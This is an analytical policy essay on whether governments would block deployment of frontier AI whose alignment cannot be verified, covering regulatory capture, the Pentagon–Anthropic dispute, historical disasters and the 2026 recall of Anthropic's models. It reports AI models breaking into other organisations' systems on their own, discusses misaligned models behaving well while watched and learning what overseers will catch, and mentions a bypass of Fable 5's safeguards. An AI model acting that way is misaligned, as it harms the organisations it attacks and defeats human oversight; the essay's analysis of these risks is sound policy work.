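Anthropic's answer is partly in the thresholds. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of the framework, the rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. A start-up below both financial limits would be exempt, however large its model, so the costs would fall on Anthropic and its biggest rivals. This is a good reply on behalf of small firms but a weaker one for a large company that publishes open-weight models, which would have to pass the tests and could not later recall the copies. The exemption could also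 leave a small firm's misaligned model outside the rules.

The industry's history gives Anthropic some further support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but it observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, although large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. It expects other groups to try to influence an AI regulator too, including doctors, lawyers and teachers whose work AI threatens. They might push it to block too much. Accusations of capture can also be self-interested, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some made by companies opposed to regulation.

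Anthropic asked for a government power to block models, and two days after the essay, officials issued the order that took its own newest models offline. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had alerted the officials to the security flaw. In that case, information from industry helped stop a deployment.

The choice of evaluator may be the part of Anthropic's framework most open to capture. The framework would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and Amodei would allow private organisations to do the testing under government inspection. If developers chose and paid their evaluators, an evaluator that failed too many models could lose customers. Wei and colleagues list influence over private auditors among their 15 mechanisms of capture and suggest funding auditors independently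 of industry. A government agency could do the testing instead, but it would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

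## The case that governments want frontier AI deployed

Companies need to lobby less when officials already want their product. States buy frontier AI for their armed forces and intelligence agencies, subsidise the chips and data centres it needs, and compete with one another to lead the field. A government that puts these interests ahead of regulation may be least willing to stop the most capable systems, because it wants those most.

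### Why officials might prefer to go ahead

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argued that people who worry about AI should not want governments to control it, because of governments' incentives. Almost all the harm from an existential catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so short-sighted officials can ignore it, just as they leave public debt and climate change to later generations. Tabarrok expected military competition to lead governments to put AI into weapons whatever rules they set for companies. Governments also engage in rent-seeking, doing favours for small organised groups at everyone else's expense. At a congressional hearing in 2023, one senator asked about royalties for the singer Garth Brooks. Another quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence,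 and suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs.

Tabarrok does not predict that governments will leave AI alone. The precedent is nuclear technology, where governments cracked down on civilian use while racing one another to build weapons. A government that treated AI the same way might block a model's commercial release but keep using the model itself.

The point about borders is weaker than it looks, because a US official who cared only about Americans would still count a 1% chance of human extinction as 3.4 million expected deaths, from a population of about 340 million. To ignore a risk of that size, the official would have to disbelieve it or expect the disaster to happen under a successor. The comparison with climate change relies on a long delay, but AI might become dangerous within a few years. Disbelief is harder to rule out. Seth Herd, who commented on the post,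 thought very few people in government understood the argument, so nobody had yet seen how they would respond to it.

Another reader asked why anyone should trust companies instead, since they look only to the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that the price of an asset reflects its future income, so a retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil before selling the farm, while a departing politician does not. But a company's share price reflects only the losses its owners would bear, which would be a tiny part of the losses from a global catastrophe. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are also badly wrong in important ways.

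The best-known reply to Tabarrok's post was a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly out of disillusionment with the direction of the policy debate. Kokotajlo objected that supporters of regulation already knew how often it fails, but wanted to try it because they thought disaster was even more likely if AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) went unregulated. Kokotajlo compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. Richard Ngo, another commenter, distrusted that kind of reasoning because people who think everything is doomed may be mistaken, and a desperate measure could then do great harm, for example if governments turned out to be worse at alignment than companies.

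Kokotajlo supported only some kinds of new AI regulation. The minimum proposal was for developers to tell the public what their internal systems could do and publish their reasons for believing that each system had the goals they intended. The maximum was a single AGI project under the United Nations. Kokotajlo would have welcomed a pause but did not expect one, because "the corporations are too powerful", and feared that a weaker scheme would exempt the largest of them. So the two disagree much more about what to ask of governments than about what governments will do without pressure, which is the question that bears on the deployment premise.

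### The state as customer

The US armed forces already buy from most of the leading developers. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) described an intimate relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

President Trump made faster adoption official policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It gives them 120 days to change their buying procedures so that staff no longer have less capable AI than the public. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum, which replaced one from the Biden administration, as a shift in priority from cautious governance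 to speed of adoption.

The same memorandum requires the systems that agencies adopt to be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. Armed forces have their own reasons to insist on this, since a commander cannot plan around a weapon that might not respond to commands. A military could therefore reject a system that a careless company would be willing to sell.

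However, this requirement would probably not keep out an unverifiable system. Engineers can try to make a system controllable and fail, and people will see nothing to correct if a misaligned model behaves well for as long as they are watching. Agencies also had the same 120-day deadline for submitting standard testing and verification methods as for faster purchasing, so they did not have to settle the methods first.

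White House policy also forbids any arrangement that would let a company disable or degrade a system the military depends on, or materially change it without federal knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. The ban makes sense for a military that might otherwise lose its software mid-battle. But it also means a developer that discovered after delivery that a model was misaligned could not withdraw it on its own, and would have to persuade the customer to stop using it.

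### The state as investor and rival

Governments are also spending heavily on the industry. *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. She put the cost of Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more. In the United States, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip manufacturing, and in August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel. China set up its third national chip fund in 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

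None of this money depends on the release of a particular model. A computing centre can run a safe model as easily as a dangerous one, and a government that has paid for the centre could lose far more from a disaster that turned the public against AI than from blocking one product. Stopping every unverifiable system would conflict more with these investments, because it might mean stopping every frontier model, which would leave the new centres with much less to run.

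Rivalry gives governments a more direct reason to deploy. NSPM-11 aims for "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The White House called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*, and China's State Council set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In May, Trump gave the lead over China as a reason for postponing his order on frontier AI, although the two governments have since held talks on the subject.

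When countries race to deploy AI, whether it is pointless for one to hold back alone depends on how the risks from their systems are related. Suppose that each of two countries would create a 5% risk of global catastrophe by deploying its best system. If the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 9.75% when both deploy and 5% when only one does, so a country can cut the risk almost in half by holding back, even if its rival deploys. But if both systems share a flaw, so that either both would cause the catastrophe or neither would, the risk is 5% in both cases and holding back alone does not reduce it. Officials who dismiss restraint because a rival will not join in are either assuming something close to the second case or are more worried about losing the race than about the danger from the system.

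Rivalry can also lead a government to restrict a model. The law firm HSF Kramer describes a US policy of seeking unfettered access to AI for the government while limiting foreigners' access, and officials used export-control law to force Anthropic's models offline in June. This fits Tabarrok's prediction quite well. A state that worries about its rivals has a much stronger motive to keep a powerful model from them than to give it up itself.

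### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic remove limits on the use of its model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War) signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn, in talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses".

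Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, the Pentagon might treat Anthropic as essential and obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

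Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary whose four-page memo justified the designation, wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

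Disputes under each law go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising them and had denied it a chance to respond first. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during combat, but no one challenged the evidence that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

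Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law's broader definition covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no kill switch. The judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour when training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

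Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling confuses open licensing terms with sabotage.

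The Pentagon's supporters see a practical problem, whatever Anthropic's motives. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on non-military work.

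On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was already introducing frontier models tuned for military use. Yet other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest work. In April, while the dispute was in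 court, the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly began using Mythos, the model whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed officials.

### A dispute about use

The episode is strong evidence that a government may push a developer towards fewer restrictions and punish it for refusing. According to Lin's order, Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and other developers will have noticed. If a government does not stop a dangerous system, the next safeguard is the developer's own caution, and in this case officials gave developers a financial reason to be less cautious.

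The episode is much weaker evidence about how governments treat unverified alignment. The two bans were promises about how the customer would use Claude. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model, so deleting them would not have changed how aligned Claude was. The Pentagon also did not ask to skip safety testing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone approves it for operations. The Pentagon did demand the right to every lawful use, but that did not mean it planned to let Claude choose targets.

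The two questions overlap most on autonomous weapons. Anthropic thought its model was not reliable enough for them, and the Pentagon, as the customer, insisted on judging that for itself. They disagreed over who should decide whether a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Claude's opacity came up as an argument for excluding it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If opacity were sufficient grounds for exclusion, officials would have had to exclude every frontier model. Instead, they replaced Claude with other companies' models after falling out with Anthropic over its terms and its public criticism. In this case, at least, the government was willing to use systems it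 could not fully understand as long as it trusted the supplier.

### One agency to promote and police

A government can want an industry to grow and still regulate its safety. For decades, US law required the Federal Aviation Administration both to promote air travel and to keep it safe. Safety often helps the industry grow, because frightened passengers do not buy tickets, and flying became much safer while the agency had both duties. Even so, Congress removed the duty to promote the industry in 1996, after a ValuJet crash that year drew criticism of the dual role.

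Nuclear power is a clearer example of the conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for encouraging them, licensing their reactors and protecting the public. The commission also made the country's nuclear weapons. In 1961 it put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both promotion and regulation. Public hearings on emergency cooling systems began in 1972. Experts from government laboratories questioned the commission's safety criteria at the hearings, and critics concluded that the commission was too committed to nuclear power to judge it fairly.

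Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected civilian reactors, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, promotion and the weapons programme. The regulator's staff no longer answered to people whose success depended on building more reactors.

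The United States has a similar overlap in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA as the lead agency for the classified tests that determine which models qualify for voluntary government review before release. NSPM-11 also requires the NSA, among other agencies, to adopt the most advanced models quickly. The tests measure a model's skill at cyber operations, so a high score may be both a sign of danger and a reason to adopt the model. An agency with no use for the models could judge them more impartially, although it might still need the NSA's expertise.

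The United States took 20 years to separate nuclear regulation from promotion, and the separation did not end the conflict between them. The commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The president and Congress can also put pressure on the regulator, since the president appoints its members and Congress writes its mandate. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the regulator to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear energy.

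The new regulator also had no authority over nuclear weapons. An AI regulator set up the same way could block a commercial release, but it would have no authority over a system the armed forces wanted for themselves unless Congress gave it that authority.

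## The case that governments act once a danger is visible

Some people expect governments to stop dangerous AI systems once something has visibly gone wrong, even if officials ordinarily move slowly, listen to industry and want the technology. They have in mind cases like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept some of its predecessor's enthusiasm for reactors but stopped issuing new reactor licences after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

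### How a disaster becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon spent four years in the late 1970s asking people in Washington which health and transport issues they were working on, and why. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently of one another:

- *Problems*: conditions that people have come to think the government should do something about, often because of a statistic or a crisis.
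- *Policies*: proposals that specialists draft and revise, sometimes for years before any politician wants them.
- *Politics*: the national mood, election results, changes of administration and pressure from organised groups.

Major change becomes likely when the three come together in a "policy window". Kingdon gave a large role to policy entrepreneurs, people who have a favourite proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. In Kingdon's account, a crisis alone was rarely enough, and it usually had to confirm something people already suspected or be one of several similar events.

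Policy windows are often short, and most close before anyone uses them. Attention tends to move to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist already (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a potential *focusing event* as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group. It also becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time, so officials and industry have no head start in deciding how to describe it.

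Birkland found that such events have very different effects in different fields. According to a summary by the book distributor Woodslane, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, while Three Mile Island had less concrete results because the field was already polarised. Even after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress took 17 months to pass the law.

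Kingdon's model is easier to apply to the past than to the future. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, acknowledges that critics say researchers use the model's terms inconsistently. If a law passed, an analyst can always say that a window had opened. The model's one prediction that someone could check in advance is that a disaster with no prepared proposal will probably not lead to a major law.

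### Two drugs, a reactor and an airliner

| Case | Harm | Could an agency already withhold approval? | Time to action | Main new requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | No | About 8 months from the first reports to a new law | Manufacturers must prove that a drug is safe before selling it |
| Thalidomide, 1960–62 | An estimated 10,000 or more children with birth defects, 17 of them in the US | Yes, but a firm could start selling if officials did nothing for 60 days | US approval withheld from the start; 87 days from the main newspaper report to a new law | Explicit approval before sale, and proof that the drug works |
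| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partial meltdown, no detectable effects on health | Yes | A pause in licensing within about two months | Better operator training, emergency plans, two resident inspectors per plant |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths | Yes | US grounding 135 days after the first crash and 3 days after the second | Redesigned software, new pilot training, fuller disclosure to the regulator |

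In 1937, an American company could legally sell a medicine that nobody had tested for toxicity. Doctors had safely used the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in tablets. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid version by dissolving the drug in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison. Its laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity.

When the deaths began, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to finding the bottles. Ballentine (1981) explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the agency could seize them only for misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied that they contained alcohol. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal authority to seize it. The searchers recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons, but they were too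 late to save the more than 100 people who died, all of them from the missing gallons.

A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. According to the FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, public outcry over the elixir deaths pushed the bill through and reshaped its rules on drugs. The episode fits Kingdon's model well, since specialists had a bill ready and the deaths gave politicians a reason to pass it. It also shifted the FDA's work from mostly confiscating bad drugs toward overseeing the evaluation of new ones, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*.

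Thalidomide is the case closest to an unverifiable AI system. In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States as a sedative. The application went to Frances Kelsey, one of seven full-time and four part-time reviewers at the FDA. Near the end of the 60-day review period, she asked for better evidence. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) notes that Kelsey did not necessarily think the drug was unsafe. Merrell had not shown that it was safe, as a 1938 law required.

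Kelsey began holding thalidomide back about a year before researchers in Germany and Australia linked it to birth defects, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, so the drug is an odd example of governments acting once a danger is visible. Kelsey could act before the danger was visible because the United States had put the burden of proof on manufacturers after an earlier disaster.

Her refusal did not keep thalidomide out of the country entirely, because Merrell had already given it to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge. The agency had to launch another nationwide recall. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* also recounts that Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly about drug prices and misleading advertising. After the story broke in July 1962, Kefauver added safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and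 both houses passed the bill unanimously. As Kingdon would expect, lawmakers used the opening to address other problems too. The new requirement to prove that a drug works would not have kept out thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room instruments indicated that it was closed, so the operators misunderstood the accident and made it worse by cutting back the emergency water. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, about two million people nearby received an average radiation dose of roughly 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

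The commission responded without needing a new law. In reply to a request on 4 May 1979 for a moratorium on licensing a plant, it said it would issue no new reactor licences until it had finished evaluating the accident (NRC, 2021). The pause on full-power licences lasted until August 1980.

Birkland concludes that the accident had less concrete results, while NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* says it affected nuclear regulation more than any other single event. Both can be right, because Congress was divided over nuclear power and did comparatively little, while the regulator already had the authority to rewrite its own requirements. The hours its inspectors spent checking plants had doubled by the early 1980s.

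The effect also faded in the 1990s. According to the NRC's short history, a consulting firm working for the industry called the commission's policies a "serious threat to America's nuclear energy resource" in 1994, and by then the commission was trying to identify rules that cost more than they were worth. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* says the Republican Congress of the 1990s attacked the stricter regime. Some of the easing was reasonable, since plants had become safer and risk analysis had improved.

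The 737 MAX shows that a regulator with full legal power can still hesitate. In October 2018 one of the planes crashed off Indonesia after software called MCAS, relying on a single faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed its nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to make sure pilots knew how to respond, and it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A House transportation committee investigation later disclosed that in December 2018 the agency's analysts had estimated that the unmodified design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the United States did so on 13 March, after most other countries.

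The FAA kept the plane grounded in the United States for 20 months, despite the cost to one of the country's largest exporters. Boeing had to make MCAS compare two sensors and limit how often it could push the nose down. In December 2020, Congress also required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about such systems and tightened control over the company employees who do certification work for the agency.

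In three of the four cases, an agency could already refuse or suspend approval, so it could act without new legislation. Congress mainly changed how later cases would be handled. In 1937, the FDA had to use a labeling law to deal with a poison. American officials were in a similar position in June 2026, when they took Anthropic's models offline under export-control law, which Congress had not written to keep unsafe AI off the domestic market.

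### Disasters that changed little

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The attack met every part of Birkland's definition. A proposal to extend background checks to gun shows and online sales was ready, and about nine in ten Americans supported it in polls. On 17 April 2013 it won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Some states tightened their laws, but Congress passed no major gun law until 2022, after further massacres.

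Kingdon's model can explain the failure as a missing politics stream. Opponents of gun control were well organised and voted on the issue, while most supporters of background checks did not. The comparison with AI is limited because millions of Americans already owned guns and the Constitution protects that ownership. But the case shows that a government may not act even after a visible tragedy, with a bill prepared and overwhelming support in the polls.

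People usually compile lists of disasters that led to regulation by starting from the laws, so the lists leave out cases like Sandy Hook. Suppose 50 disasters happen and 10 lead to a strong law. If writers discuss eight of those 10 but only one of the other 40, their readers will think that governments respond eight times out of nine, when the true rate is one in five. The selection of the four cases above has this bias. All four are also American, and three involve deaths or birth defects that doctors or investigators could trace to a particular product. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that focusing events work differently across fields and over time.

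There is also an opposite bias, because nothing newsworthy happens when an official blocks a dangerous product before it hurts anyone. Kelsey became famous because other countries had sold thalidomide. If every regulator had refused it, nobody would know how much harm they had prevented, and some might remember her as a bureaucrat who kept a useful sedative from patients.

### Alarm over AI in 2026

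In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that had found thousands of software flaws, and chose to give access only to selected organisations. Nobody had died, but the announcement fits the part of Birkland's definition about events that suggest greater harm to come. Officials and the public could easily imagine what criminals or a hostile state might do with such a model.

The administration took office promising to remove obstacles to AI. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

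The CHRO Association, a trade body for personnel executives, attributes the change to models such as Mythos and suggests the approaching midterm elections may have played a part. It also notes that the new measures match much of what the administration had earlier rescinded. Kingdon's model would predict this. The Biden administration had created CAISI's predecessor and signed the first testing agreements in 2024, so when Mythos arrived, officials had a scheme they could expand within weeks.

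However, that scheme relied on developers' consent, as did the review in Trump's June executive order. CBS News (2026) reported that officials finalised the testing framework in August but that the White House had not published it as of 10 September.

In the meantime, other events had come closer to the danger in the deployment premise. Mythos was alarming because of what people might do with it, whereas the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had acted on their own. More disclosures followed OpenAI's in July, and by early September CBS News was describing an AI hacking incident revealed by Anthropic as the fourth of its kind. These systems did damage that their developers had not intended, at real organisations outside the test environment.

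These incidents had some weaknesses as focusing events. The public learned of them from the companies involved, which could choose the wording and the timing. The victims were firms, and there was little to photograph. The incidents were also no longer rare, since four happened in one summer, although Kingdon thought a series could persuade people who had dismissed a single case as a fluke.

Governments have responded much as they did in the older cases. Authorities that already had powers used them, as the EU's AI Office did when it began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Members of the US Congress introduced bills, including some that would have let the government block a release, but had not agreed on such a power by early December.

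It is too early to call that a failure. Eight months had passed since the Mythos announcement. Congress took about that long to respond to the elixir, when it already had a five-year-old bill, and twice as long to pass the oil spill law. But any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### What the public wants

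Polls suggest that voters would support a stop, though much depends on what the pollsters asked. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 US adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or have AI develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Keeping the rules won by 80% to 9%.

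That autumn, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 US adults about superhuman AI, and 64% thought either that it should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or that it should never be developed.

Neither question directly measures support for approval before release. Gallup combined AI safety with data security, so someone who cared only about privacy would have chosen the same answer. The 64% figure includes both people who want proof and people who want a permanent ban, and it concerns development rather than release. It is still the best evidence of support for putting the burden of proof on developers. In the institute's May 2026 poll of Republican voters, 87% supported a blocking power, but this is less relevant to unverifiable systems because a model that "threatens national security" sounds like one that officials have already shown to be dangerous. Both 2025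 surveys also predate Mythos.

Kingdon distinguished the national mood from poll results. Officials were influenced by their own sense of what voters would reward or punish, which they picked up from letters, meetings and election campaigns as much as from surveys. Support for background checks was higher than any of these AI figures except perhaps the 87%, and senators could still safely vote against the checks. Politicians losing their seats for opposing AI safety rules would be a better sign of political will than polls.

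### Whether the first failure would be a useful warning

All four historical disasters left the government able to respond, but a misaligned system that had gained enough power might not. In Carlsmith's argument, the final harm is that humanity permanently loses control, and nobody could then hold hearings as Kefauver did. The view that governments act once a danger is visible therefore depends on a smaller failure coming first.

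AI systems may well cause visible harm before they cause a catastrophe, because they vary widely in ability and many will be strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to cause a catastrophe. The hacking incidents of 2026 are evidence for this, since they were real failures outside the laboratory and everyone recovered. But a long period without incidents would not be reassuring because, as Carlsmith points out, more capable systems can better predict what people will catch.

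The smaller failures are more reassuring the more often governments learn from them. Suppose that each serious failure has a probability *q* of being irreversible, and that each recoverable one has a probability *p* of leading to an effective rule. If failures continue until one of these things happens, the chance that the rule comes first is (1 − *q*)*p* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*). This is 95% when *q* is 1% and *p* is 20%. It falls to 64% if *q* is 10%, and to 31% if *p* is also only 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a government can safely ignore several warnings only while failures are very unlikely to be irreversible. *q* will probably rise as systems become more capable, and *p* will fall if people get used to incidents.

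People may also misread a failure. The FAA treated the fault behind the first 737 MAX crash as one that trained pilots could handle, and the operators at Three Mile Island trusted an instrument that was wrong. Those who know most about a failure may have reasons to play it down. Massengill first sent telegrams asking for the elixir back without mentioning that it could kill, and one South Carolina doctor told an inspector that none of his patients had died, although four had. After an AI system breaks into another company's computers, its developer could honestly blame a weak test environment, a badly worded instruction or a model that pursued its task too eagerly. The developer could address any of these causes with a narrow repair, without having to show that its next model is aligned.

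Even when officials understand an event correctly, they may respond with rules aimed at something other than misalignment. Mythos made them worry about cyberattacks, and the natural remedies are to test models for hacking ability and to limit who may use them. These rules mainly address misuse, though they would also give a misaligned model that was good at hacking fewer opportunities to do harm. A misaligned model that was unremarkable at hacking could still pass the tests and go on sale.

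Drug regulation gives the best reason to think that a small failure could help with a different and larger one. After the elixir killed people because it contained a poisonous solvent, diethylene glycol, Congress required manufacturers to prove that every new drug was safe. This general rule allowed Kelsey to hold back thalidomide 22 years later, though its danger was of an entirely different kind and had not yet been discovered. Congress could have just banned the solvent, but that would not have stopped thalidomide.

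## What the US executive branch did in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government made Anthropic take its two newest models offline, although nobody had reported any harm from them. Congress, by contrast, had regulated drugs and oil tankers in response to disasters. Yet ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order ruling out mandatory licensing, and in September he told AI companies to police themselves. The administration's reasons for being willing to stop some deployments and not others help predict how it would treat an unverifiable system.

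### A voluntary review of hacking ability

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public might have to wait longer.

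The order gives officials no new way to hold back a model that worries them. A developer could hand over its model, be told it was dangerous, and still release it on day 31. The review is also based entirely on hacking ability, not alignment.

Trump added that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, observed that he could not lawfully have created such a scheme without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. But the order left agencies' other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department soon used its power to control exports.

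### From a phone call to a recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before criminals exploit them.

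*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

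On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Frantic calls followed, then a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By 10 pm both models were offline.

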